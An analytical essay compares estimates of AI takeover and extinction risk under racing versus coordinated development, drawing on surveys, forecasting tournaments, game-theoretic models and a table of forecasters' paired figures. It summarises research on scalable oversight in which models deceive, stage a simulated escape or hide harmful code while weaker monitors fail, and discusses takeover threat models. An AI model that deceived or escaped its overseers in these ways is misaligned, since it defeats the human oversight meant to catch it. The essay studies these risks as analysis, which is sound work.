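In the AI Impacts survey, the group asked about extinction from a failure to control AI gave a mean probability of 19.4%, while the group asked about extinction from AI advances in general gave 16.2%. These answers are inconsistent, because the general probability includes extinction from a failure to control AI and so cannot be the lower of the two. The gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, and the means differed in the same direction in 2022. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

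Wording also affects researchers' forecasts of AI progress. In 2023, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2116. These events are nearly the same, although AI Impacts' questions about them also differed in other ways.

Question wording can have much larger effects on people without technical training. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. Estimates were much lower when the graduates saw example odds for other unlikely events, and answers to different versions were nearly six orders of magnitude apart (six orders of magnitude is the difference between 5% and one in 20 million). People answering in percentages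 may choose 1% to mean "very unlikely", even though most disasters they call very unlikely have a far lower chance of happening. Grace and colleagues thought that AI researchers' quantitative training might protect them from some of this effect.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used wording slightly closer to describing a race. It gave the audience at a Harvard event a version of AI Impacts' general question with an added parenthesis about "unimpeded" development. Before the event, the audience's median answer fell in the 40–60% band and its mean was 50.5%. If "unimpeded" led people to picture development that nobody slowed down, that could explain part of the difference from AI Impacts' 5% median. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, picked from bands instead of entering a number, and answered more than two years after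 AI Impacts' respondents, so the effect of the added word can't be isolated.

These problems could also affect a paired question. If a format makes people divide all their estimates by 1,000, a fall from 10% to 5% becomes a fall from 0.01% to 0.005%. The risk halves in both cases, but the reduction shrinks from 5 percentage points to 0.005. Ratios are therefore safer than differences when comparing surveys with different formats. Asking one person for both numbers creates another problem, because they may infer from the question that the numbers should differ.

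AI Impacts could avoid that suggestion because it already gives different wordings to random groups. It could ask one group about the risk in a race and another about the risk assuming an agreement. With 660 people in each group and answers about as varied as in 2023, the survey would have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.5-percentage-point difference between the means. If researchers shared Lifland's view that an agreement would lower the risk by 47 points, the survey would easily detect the difference. It might miss the 3-point effect that both a confident optimist and a confident pessimist could expect.

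### Superforecasters and experts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to try to improve estimates through debate. Roughly half of the 169 participants were experts on AI or other dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that the tournament aimed to combine the two groups' different claims to knowledge about humanity's future. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

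The peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the tournament's median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 as 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts and 4.75% for general experts on existential risk. The 95% confidence interval for the AI experts runs from about 0.5% to 10%, so the tournament did not measure their typical view precisely. The organisers hoped that discussion would bring the groups together, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that it didn't.

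These estimates aren't conditional on whether there is a race, but a very low one still limits how much risk a forecaster can attribute to a race. Suppose a superforecaster puts the risk of extinction at 0.38% and thinks a race is at least 50% likely. Even if they see no risk without a race, their estimate of the risk in a race can be at most 0.38/0.5, or 0.76%, so an agreement could lower the risk by less than one percentage point. They could still think a takeover that people survived was much more likely, because the question was only about extinction.

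The participants' accuracy on other questions is one guide to how much weight the low estimates deserve. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of their shorter-term questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Language models did much better than either group had expected on tests such as MATH, a set of competition problems. The superforecasters' record is therefore a poor reason to prefer their estimate of AI risk, though underestimating AI progress doesn't mean they are wrong about how hard AI is to control.

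In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one group as concerned and the other as sceptical. The participants looked for questions whose answers would soon be known and would change their minds. The best questions they found explained only a small part of the gap between the groups.

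In an exercise of this kind, the answer to a question can bring the two sides' risk estimates together only if they disagree about what that answer will be. Whether there will be a race could in principle be such a question. Suppose two forecasters both put the risk at 22% with a race and 2% without one. If one thinks a race is 90% likely and the other thinks it is 10% likely, their overall estimates will be 20% and 4%. They would agree once they knew whether there was going to be a race. If they still disagreed about the risk given a race, knowing that a race had begun would not settle their argument, and they would have to discuss alignment or how AI systems could gain power.

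Estimates also depend on the length of the forecast. Some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years, as 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes. They may agree with the concerned group about the danger but expect it to arrive later. In their view, a ten-year agreement made now could easily expire before it did any good.

### Questions that come in pairs

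The institute came closer to a paired estimate in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. The study tested a way of finding informative questions. Forecasters start with a distant outcome, propose earlier events that might lead to it or prevent it, and estimate the risk with and without each event. A good early event has a reasonable chance of happening and would change the estimate a great deal.

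In August 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus opened a series of ten questions that came out of the study. The main one asks whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) also invites people to forecast that outcome with and without each of four events. A market on the study's questions, listed in Mantic's *Conditional on the following events*, shows what the events are:

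- AI causes "administrative disempowerment" before 2030;
- revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030;
- someone shuts down an AI system before 2050 because it has sought power;
- an AI catastrophe happens before 2050 and the response is insufficient.

Of these questions, the one about revenue is the closest to a question about speed. The market's probability of catastrophe if revenue kept doubling was at least twice its probability if revenue didn't. But fast revenue growth could simply reflect more capable AI, which would raise the risk however companies behaved. Companies could also race while losing money.

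The question about the response to a catastrophe is closest to the subject of coordination, but it compares a good response with a bad one only after something has gone badly wrong. A good response then, like the shutdowns that Kokotajlo's players agreed to once a rogue AI was loose, is little evidence about an agreement made in time to prevent the emergency.

In a pilot study, METR (2025), which measures what AI systems can do, asked experts and superforecasters to suppose that AI matches top human researchers at various AI research tasks by 2027. They estimated how likely AI progress would then be to become more than three times faster, and whether such an acceleration would have extreme effects on society, including catastrophe. This separates the danger of fast progress from the chance that it happens. Speed is only part of the danger of a race, though, because rivals could also cut their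 safety budgets without going any faster.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, people in industry, economists and successful forecasters. The panel has covered security and geopolitics. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports results from April and May 2026 on the timing of rapid AI progress and AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, the institute asked around the same time about the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's population. An engineered pandemic could fit that description without any AI system being misaligned, so the answer would be hard to compare with Greenblatt's or Lifland's estimates of takeover.

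Disagreement about timelines would also complicate a question about racing. A panellist who, unlike Kokotajlo, did not expect AGI until 2050 might think that a race over the next five years would produce little more than better chatbots. She might answer 1% even if she thought a race to superintelligence would be very dangerous. The question would show whether she and Kokotajlo disagreed about alignment only if it told panellists to assume that the race produces superintelligence.

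### Why a market on extinction cannot pay out

Prediction market prices normally reflect traders' beliefs because people with better information can make money. Suppose one contract pays $1 if AI wipes out humanity by the end of 2100, and another pays $1 if it doesn't. A trader who thinks extinction is 30% likely would normally pay up to 30 cents for the first contract, but this one is worth nothing to her because she could never spend the winnings. The second contract pays in every future in which she could use the money. Even a pessimist should therefore bet on survival, and the price of the extinction contract should fall towards zero whatever traders believe.

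Long delays can instead keep the price of an extinction contract too high. At 4% interest, a guaranteed dollar at the end of 2100 is worth about 5 cents in 2026. If the extinction contract costs 60 cents, the survival contract costs about 40 cents. Nobody who planned to hold the survival contract until 2100 would pay that for something worth about 5 cents, so the extinction contract could stay at 60 cents even if every trader thought extinction was almost impossible. Paying interest on traders' deposits would reduce this problem but would not help the winners of a bet on extinction. Traders can also profit by selling early, but then they are betting on what other traders will think.

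Sites that award points instead of money have a similar problem. If humanity survives, a forecaster who gave extinction a 0% chance scores better than one who gave it 20%. If it doesn't, nobody is left to check the scores. A forecaster who cares only about ranking therefore does best by entering the lowest number the site allows, though many presumably give their honest opinions anyway.

Making the market conditional on a treaty would not solve this, because traders would still have no use for winnings from extinction. The operator could open one market for worlds with a treaty and another for worlds without, and refund every trade in the market whose condition was not met. But if both prices fell to about 1%, the treaty would seem to make no difference, even if every trader thought it would halve the risk.

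Markets on smaller disasters or early warning signs can pay out, which is one advantage of the events in *Conditional Trees*. For example, traders could bet on whether an AI system will escape its developer's control in the next two years, with and without an agreement. Estimating the probability of takeover from those prices would still require judging how much evidence a small failure provides about a large one.

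*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends another approach, reciprocal scoring, in which skilled forecasters predict each other's judgements. An organiser could ask forecasters to estimate the risk in a race and under an agreement, compare each estimate with the median of a separate group, and pay the winners within days. The drawback is that this rewards forecasters for knowing what others think. A forecaster who found a good reason to believe the whole group was wrong would lose money by acting on it, unless she expected the others to find it too.

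## Models that turn assumptions about racing into a risk figure

Modellers write down their assumptions, so anyone can change one and see what happens to the result, whereas most people who answer a survey or a forecasting question give a probability without showing how they reached it.

Racing could raise the risk by leading developers to take fewer precautions, which would make a catastrophe more likely. A modeller can derive the size of each of these two effects from simpler assumptions or just choose a number for it. If the modeller chooses both numbers, the resulting risk figure is still a personal judgement about racing, even if the calculation is complex.

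### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that later researchers have built on, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so each unit of safety sets a team back by one unit of capability. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

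A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with dropping precautions. When µ is 10, a team that drops all its precautions gains one unit, while differences in skill can be as large as ten units.

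Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when:

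ε × se/µ = ε/n, so s = µ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. For two bitter rivals with e = 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2 and the risk is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams take full precautions.

A team that knows its own capability x but not its rivals' chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. In the two-team example that is x/2. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages 2/3, so its safety level averages 1/3 and the risk is 67%.

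If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. A leader at 0.8 with a bitter rival (e = 1) at 0.6 chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% risk. This formalizes the plan to use a lead to work on safety, and shows that a narrow lead leaves little room for it. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is again 67%.

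| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Risk if nobody knows any capabilities | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, which surprised its authors. The result applies to teams that are still racing, whereas an agreement such as the one in *AI 2040* would open each side's work to inspection by the other so that both could stop. If the agreement collapsed, that openness would become dangerous, because each side would know exactly how close its rival was. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

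The model derives the result that competition reduces safety, but it assumes the link between safety and disaster, including that complete precautions (s = 1) always work. A team with no competitors would choose s = 1 and face no risk, so the entire 50% in the example comes from racing.

Anyone who thinks alignment may be too hard even for a careful developer would reject the assumption that complete precautions always work. Suppose complete precautions still fail 40% of the time, a figure that has to come from outside game theory. This lowers the value of every team's success by the same proportion, so when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the teams choose the same safety level as before. The risk is then 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%, with the race and 40% without it. Ending the race lowers the risk by 30 percentage points instead of 50, and the odds ratio is 3.5.

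### A simulation that favours racing

The blogger niplav (2024), in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, used a Monte Carlo simulation to compare two policies for the United States, racing China to transformative AI or holding back while China went ahead alone. The simulation draws each uncertain quantity at random many thousands of times and averages the results.

The main inputs are the risk of an existential catastrophe in each case and the value of the future if there isn't one. A catastrophe is worth 0, and a future in which an international project builds the AI is worth 1.

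| Who builds the AI | Average risk | Average value if there is no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The United States, after a race | 10% | 0.95 |
| China, after a race | 20% | 0.80 |
| China, after the United States holds back | 15% | 0.85 |
| An international project | 2% | 1 |

Each risk is the mean of a distribution. For an American victory, niplav used a beta(2,18) distribution, which has a mean of 2/(2 + 18), or 10%. The spread hardly matters here because the comparison uses averages.

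An American victory was worth 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, and a Chinese victory was worth 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The simulated races averaged 0.754, which implies that the United States won about 53% of them. Holding back was worth 0.722, slightly less than racing.

Racing makes almost no difference to the risk of catastrophe in niplav's model. If the United States races, it wins 53% of the time and the average risk is 14.7%, compared with 15% if it holds back. The advantage of racing comes from the better future that niplav expects after an American victory. The risk from a Chinese project is five percentage points higher in a race, but niplav chose that difference as an input.

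The 53% is also surprisingly low given that niplav gave the United States a one-year lead. The program drew the two countries' completion dates separately from distributions that stretch over decades, so the lead had little effect. A reader suggested setting China's date a year after the American one, give or take a year. The United States would then win about 84% of races, the value of racing would rise to 0.82, and the average risk would fall to 11.6%. Correcting this flaw would therefore strengthen the case for racing.

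The post also tested a case in which the United States tried to persuade other countries, including China, to join an international project. If the attempt failed, China built the AI alone. Trying was worth 0.748 with a 10% chance of success, a little less than racing, and 0.774 with a 20% chance. The post therefore recommends trying if the chance is at least 20%, though trying matches racing at about 13%. With the corrected lead, it would match racing at about 38%.

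Another reader objected that the model makes China certain to get there first if the United States holds back, although China might well slow down too. This reader had built a rough draft of a similar model and could make racing look good only with contrived inputs. niplav accepted the point but did not know how to model it. Others complained that hardly any supporters of a pause want the United States to stop while China continues.

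In the same exchange, niplav gave a personal probability of doom of about 60%, mostly from race scenarios, and about 45% without a race. The simulation used lower figures because niplav was trying to take the perspective of a typical reader. niplav guessed that several fairly obvious safety methods would remove some of the risk, and that most of the remaining 45% came from cases where alignment was so hard that those methods didn't help.

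Those two figures give an odds ratio of 1.8, but the 60% is an overall estimate that includes some futures without a race. If niplav thought a race was 80% likely, the risk given a race would be about 64%, and the odds ratio would be 2.1.

These beliefs reverse the simulation's result. If the risk is 60% in a race, whoever wins, and 45% if China builds the AI alone, with the other inputs unchanged, racing is worth about 0.35 and holding back about 0.47. The title's claim that a race can be better depends on risk figures that its author did not believe.

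### When a state would choose to stop

A state might prefer to stop if the risk is high enough, even if it cares only about itself. A simple game gives the threshold. Let V be the value of winning the race, D the cost of a catastrophe and q the probability that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it. If neither side builds it, each gets 0. A state whose rival has paused would get (1 − q)V − qD by building, so it does better to pause when:

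q > V/(V + D)

The threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The formula omits the harm from losing the race, because a rival that has paused isn't about to win.

A state above the threshold may still race if it expects its rival to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, neither side gains by cheating if it trusts the other. A treaty therefore needs to reassure both sides more than punish them, and good verification might be enough.

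The right values of V and D depend on who is deciding. Most people would probably consider extinction far more than nine times as bad as winning is good. But an ageing ruler who hopes superintelligence will save him from death might set V almost as high as D, and then only a risk close to 50% would stop him.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. Two states each choose to race or to pause for safety. If a state that races wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe, and if a state that paused wins, there is none. Racing also gives a state a speed advantage over a rival that pauses. With the risk fixed, the model's unknown is C, the cost of a catastrophe compared with a safe victory worth 1. A state prefers to pause alongside its rival when:

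C ≥ (W/r) × (1 − exp(−r/σ)) × P(rival wins) − 1

Here r is the 15% risk and σ is uncertainty about the technology. W is the winner's advantage, and at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. P(rival wins) is the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. For two equally capable states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the threshold is (1/0.15) × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. A mutual pause is stable if both states think a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good.

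A state will pause while its rival races only if its fear is much greater. A second formula puts that threshold at 8.9 for equal states. Between 1.6 and 8.9, Roussel and colleagues describe a world of trust, in which each state will pause if it is confident the other will too.

The outcome changes if one state is well ahead. Suppose the front-runner has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. Both states race if C is below about 1.4 and both pause if it is above about 3.6. Between those values, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. This weakens the case for the United States building a large lead before it negotiates, because the lead could make China less willing to stop.

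The detailed model's threshold for a mutual pause, 1.6, is much lower than the simple game's, where a 15% risk requires a catastrophe to be 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. States that pause in the detailed model can still win later, and safely, whereas in the simple game a pause means nobody ever builds the AI. Either lowering the winner's advantage (W) to 0.7 or doubling the uncertainty would halve the detailed model's threshold to about 0.8. Donald Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins suggests that he puts W close to 1.

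Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing opinion polls and the new AI safety institutes. If so, a stable pause is becoming more plausible, though they concede that competition still dominates.

Roussel and colleagues base their 15% mainly on surveys of AI researchers, including AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Those researchers were estimating the overall risk, not the danger of racing. Roussel and colleagues treat the figure as the risk in a race and assume that a mutual pause would reduce it to zero.

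Their equations do produce a new risk figure for a unilateral slowdown. If one of two equal states pauses, the other wins about 82% of the time, so the overall risk falls only from 15% to 12%. But if a front-runner with the larger lead pauses, it still wins 62% of the time, and the risk falls to about 6%. This large reduction depends on the pause setting the front-runner back by less than its lead. A halt lasting many years would probably set it back by more, and the laggard would then usually win.

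### A ban as one of four ways to survive

A race enters less directly into the calculation by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*. They list four ways in which humanity could survive the next few thousand years:

- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity;
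- people reliably detect and disable any system with a more dangerous goal.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The probability of this is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. Cappelen and colleagues use "destroyed" to mean extinction, near-extinction or a loss of human autonomy. Humanity would not count as destroyed if AI systems took political control but left people largely free.

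Someone who gives each of the four ways a 50% chance of working if the earlier ones have failed gets a risk of 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. With 10% chances the risk is 66%, and with 90% chances it is one in 10,000. Moderate disagreements about each way therefore produce a very large disagreement about the total risk. Cappelen and colleagues think it would take unreasonable confidence to get the risk below about 5%.

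Two of the paper's worked examples can show how much a ban matters. An "alignment fan" gives the four ways chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, for a risk of 21.6%. A "cultural plateau fan", who has more faith in a ban, gives 5%, 30%, 20% and 10%, for a risk of 47.9%. If a ban were impossible, their risks would be 27% and 68%. With a ban in place, both would be zero, because a ban counts only if it lasts and works. A ban therefore lowers the estimated risk far more for the person who expects alignment and oversight to fail.

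An agreement that only slowed development would not count as a ban, so it could help only by improving the chances of alignment and oversight. If it raised the alignment fan's chances for these from 50% to 70% and from 40% to 60%, respectively, the risk without a ban would fall from 27% to 10.8%, an odds ratio of 3. But those improvements are invented for the example, and the model provides no way to estimate the real ones.

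The paper discusses racing mainly as a reason why a ban is unlikely, since no single country can stop the others. It also argues that preventing accidents may make a ban less likely. In its example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030, so nobody sees a need to restrict AI, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. If this argument is right, careless racing could occasionally save humanity by causing a disaster early enough and small enough to frighten governments into acting. That would be a terrible gamble, because nobody can ensure that the first accident is small.

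### Tegmark's Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants AI companies to calculate the probability that superintelligence would escape human control. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who is said to have approved the first nuclear test after estimating the risk that it would set off a runaway reaction. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a newspaper article from May 2025, puts Compton's estimate at slightly less than one in three million. Tegmark's own paper gives a limit almost a hundred times higher and calls the story apocryphal.

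Tegmark also calculated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI could threaten humanity, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations*. It would be a mistake to use this figure as an estimate for a race to AGI, because the article doesn't say that it assumes a race, and "could threaten" is weaker than a prediction that people will lose control.

The proposal is based on *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote with three students. The researchers tested whether weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones. Language models of varying ability played four games in which one side tried to deceive or escape and the other tried to stop it. The games were a debate before a judge, the party game Mafia, a simulated escape from an AI company, and a game in which one model hid harmful behaviour in computer code and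 another inspected the code.

They used the results to estimate how well a chain of overseers would do, with each trusted system checking a slightly stronger one. Oversight generally became less reliable as the gap in ability grew. When the gap was large, the overseers usually failed in three of the games. In debate they succeeded about half the time, about what a judge would achieve by guessing.

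In the two games where the overseers did worst, they failed about 90% of the time, so Tegmark's figure may come from there. But Engels and colleagues give no value for the Compton constant. They acknowledge that their games are simple, that they told the models to misbehave, and that acting out an escape is very different from escaping. They want researchers to repeat the tests in realistic settings before treating the results as a probability of losing control. The experiments support the general worry that oversight gets harder as AI improves, but provide almost no support for a figure as precise as 90%.

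Engels and colleagues also don't vary how hard developers are competing. A race could matter if it led companies to jump to a much stronger system before they had overseers good enough to check it. Someone could test this with the same methods by estimating how much larger the jumps would be in a race, but the paper does not try to.

They do suggest how repeated attempts would add up. If p is the chance of losing control at each attempt and an attempt happens every τ years, the probability of still being in control after t years is:

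P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

With p = 10% and one attempt a year, the chance of still being in control after five years is 59%. If a race doubled the number of attempts, the chance would fall to 35%, but the developers would also have got twice as far. If reaching superintelligence takes five generations of AI at any speed, the final chance is 59% with or without a race. On this formula, a race increases the total risk only if it raises p at each step, for instance by leaving less time for tests. If p rose to 15%, the chance of keeping control through five generations would fall to 44%.

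### Which models derive an effect of racing

Only Armstrong and colleagues derive a loss of safety from competition itself. Roussel and colleagues derive when states will choose to race, but they assume the risks of racing and pausing. In niplav's simulation, the benefit of not racing is an input. Cappelen and colleagues and Engels and colleagues don't estimate an effect of racing, though their models could include one. None of the models establishes how much risk remains when developers take every precaution, which is what optimists and pessimists about alignment disagree about most.

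Even the derived effect can be almost any size, because Armstrong and colleagues don't estimate µ or e for real developers. Kokotajlo puts the risk of takeover in a race at 90% and Greenblatt at 45%. Suppose they both thought complete precautions would leave a 25% risk, which is within the range they and their co-authors gave for an international agreement. With two bitter rivals who know neither their own capabilities nor each other's, the model then reproduces Kokotajlo's estimate if µ is about 0.27 and Greenblatt's if µ is about 1.5.

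A value of 0.27 means that dropping all precautions helps a company nearly four times as much as the largest possible advantage in skill, while a value of 1.5 means it helps only two-thirds as much. Researchers could get some evidence on this from inside AI companies by finding out how much sooner a model would have been ready without its safety tests, and comparing that with the usual gap between competitors. This would give the first step of the argument some basis in observation, though it would not show how likely a catastrophe is.

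## How far the estimates differ, and whether they are independent

Game theory can show why competition makes developers less careful, but someone still has to judge how much less careful, and how dangerous that is. The table below lists nine pairs of such estimates, each comparing careless or competitive development with more careful or better coordinated development.

### The pairs on a common scale

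| Source | Outcome | Riskier case | Safer case | Risk in each | Fall in points | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | AI takeover | Almost no safety effort (his Plan E) | Ten years of international cooperation (his Plan A) | 75%, 7% | 68 | 10.7 | 40 |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Misaligned takeover | Race (Plan D in *AI 2040*) | Verified US–China agreement | 90%, 19–30% | 60–71 | 3.0–4.7 | 21–38 |
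| Lifland, 2026 | Misaligned takeover | Race (Plan D in *AI 2040*) | Verified US–China agreement | 75%, 28% | 47 | 2.7 | 7.7 |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | No effort to prevent it | The effort he expected | 50%, 15% | 35 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| AI Futures Project's worked example, 2026 | Catastrophe | Full speed | Government cap on each company's risk | 75%, 40% | 35 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | Misaligned takeover | Race (Plan D in *AI 2040*) | Verified US–China agreement | 45%, 19–30% | 15–26 | 1.5–2.4 | 1.9–3.5 |
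| Commenter on *AI 2040*, 2026 | Extinction or loss of control | Leading companies carry on as now | Only Washington and Beijing can build superintelligence | 98%, 95% | 3 | 1.03 | 2.6 |
| niplav, 2024 | Doom | Overall estimate, mostly from races | No race | 60%, 45% | 15 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Christiano's reader, 2023 (withdrawn in 2026) | Catastrophe | No treaty | Strong treaty in force | 60%, 50% | 10 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

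The 2026 figures for Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt come from Hamamoto's article. It gives Kokotajlo's and Greenblatt's individual estimates for a race, but for an agreement it gives only the authors' common range of 19–30%, so the rows for Kokotajlo and Greenblatt also show ranges.

The 98% and 95% come from a reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*. The reader gave 98% for extinction, or the loss of any real human control, if the leading companies continued roughly as they have so far. They gave 95% for extinction within three years if someone discovered a very efficient algorithm for superintelligence and only the American and Chinese governments had it. The reader's main reason for restricting research was to delay that discovery, so comparing the two figures leaves out most of the benefit the reader hoped for.

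Several better-known figures don't fit in the table. Kokotajlo's "more likely than not" and his 15% describe different events, and Shlegeris's 1% was a target. Christiano's tenfold reduction doesn't specify a starting risk. It would remove 45 percentage points from a 50% risk, for an odds ratio of 19, but only 4.5 points from a 5% risk, for an odds ratio of about 10.

The estimates rank differently depending on whether the fall in risk is measured in percentage points, as a risk ratio or as an odds ratio. Christiano's estimate and the worked example both fall by 35 points, but Christiano's falls to less than a third of its starting level and the worked example's only to about half. Lifland expects a bigger fall than Christiano in points but a smaller one as a ratio. The commenter's fall is the smallest in points and by risk ratio, but by odds ratio it is larger than those of niplav and Christiano's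 reader.

An odds ratio treats catastrophe and survival symmetrically. It multiplies how many times as likely catastrophe is in the riskier case by how many times as likely people are to avoid it in the safer case. By the commenter's estimates, catastrophe is only 1.03 times as likely if the companies carry on, but the chance of avoiding it is 2.5 times as high in the other case, 5% instead of 2%. Anyone who thinks humanity's chances are that poor might care a great deal about the extra 3 percentage points.

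### How much of the spread comes from definitions

Greenblatt's two rows have odds ratios of 40 and 1.9–3.5, so one person's estimates cover nearly the full range in the table. The cases he compared were certainly different, and his views may also have changed between October 2025 and the following summer.

Most of the 40 comes from his choice of a worse starting point and a better alternative than those in *AI 2040*. Odds ratios multiply, so the 40 can be split into three factors. Replacing the race in *AI 2040* (45%) with a world where almost nobody works on safety (75%) multiplies the odds by 3.7. The other two factors depend on his 2026 figure for an agreement. If it was 19%, the bottom of the authors' range, replacing the agreement in *AI 2040* with his own, more favourable Plan A (7%) contributes a factor of 3.1. That leaves 3.5 for the comparison between a race and an agreement as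 *AI 2040* describes them. If his figure was 30%, only 1.9 is left for that comparison.

The choice of alternative matters nearly as much in Lifland's estimates, though all four of his alternatives could be called "slowing down". His odds ratio relative to the same race is 2.0 if the United States spends its lead on safety, 2.5 if it regulates its own companies, 3.0 if it sabotages China's projects and 7.7 if the two countries reach a verified agreement.

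The estimates also cover different outcomes. *AGI catastrophe and takeover*, which tries to estimate the risk from historical comparisons, treats takeover as broader than existential risk, and existential risk as broader than extinction. Published lists of p(doom) tend to omit these distinctions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, gives about 50% for both Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton. The closest of Christiano's 2023 figures was 46%, for humanity irreversibly messing up its future, and he put AI takeover at less than half of that. Hinton has elsewhere put the risk of extinction at 10–20%. The same list gives 0% for Yann LeCun, although he calls any number a wild guess.

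Different definitions can't explain all of the disagreement, though. In 2026, Kokotajlo and Greenblatt estimated the same event under the same plans and still differed widely on the danger of a race. Kokotajlo's estimate gives odds of takeover in a race of 9 to 1, and Greenblatt's gives about 0.8 to 1. Even if they agreed exactly about Plan A, Kokotajlo's odds ratio would be 11 times Greenblatt's. Across the whole table, where definitions vary, the odds ratios span a factor of about 27.

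### Whether a model lies behind the numbers

Similar estimates from two forecasters give some reason to trust both if they came from different models, but much less if both are impressions formed by reading the same arguments. One way to tell these cases apart is to check whether a forecaster's stated mechanism yields the size of the gap between their risk estimates with and without a race, and whether changing one of the mechanism's inputs would change that gap.

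Christiano's tenfold reduction comes closest to passing, because he tied it to the share of unsafe systems that safety tests would have to catch. Anyone who expects the tests to catch 80% instead of 90% can work out a new figure. He gave no such calculation for his 50% and 15%. Niplav's 60% and 45% also lack one, since they are personal beliefs that the simulation didn't use.

Lifland's figures are partly testable because he lists inputs for each plan, including the length of takeoff. Takeoff lasts 1.1 years in Plan C and about 6 in Plan A, and the odds of a misaligned takeover fall from 1.5 to 0.39. On average, each doubling of takeoff length divides the odds by about 1.7. At that rate, Plan C's slightly longer takeoff would explain only about 1 of the 15 percentage points of risk separating it from Plan D, so a reader who disagreed with Lifland about the length of takeoff would not know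 how far to adjust his risk figures.

One estimate in the alignment roadmap that Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote for *AI 2040* assumes that the speed-up in safety research equals the speed-up in AI research generally, raised to the power of 0.6. If AI research runs 15 times as fast as before, safety research runs only about five times as fast (15^0.6 ≈ 5.1), so people and AI systems do about a third as much safety work for each step in capability. This gives a rate at which safety falls behind, but calculating a probability of takeover would also require knowing how much safety work is enough.

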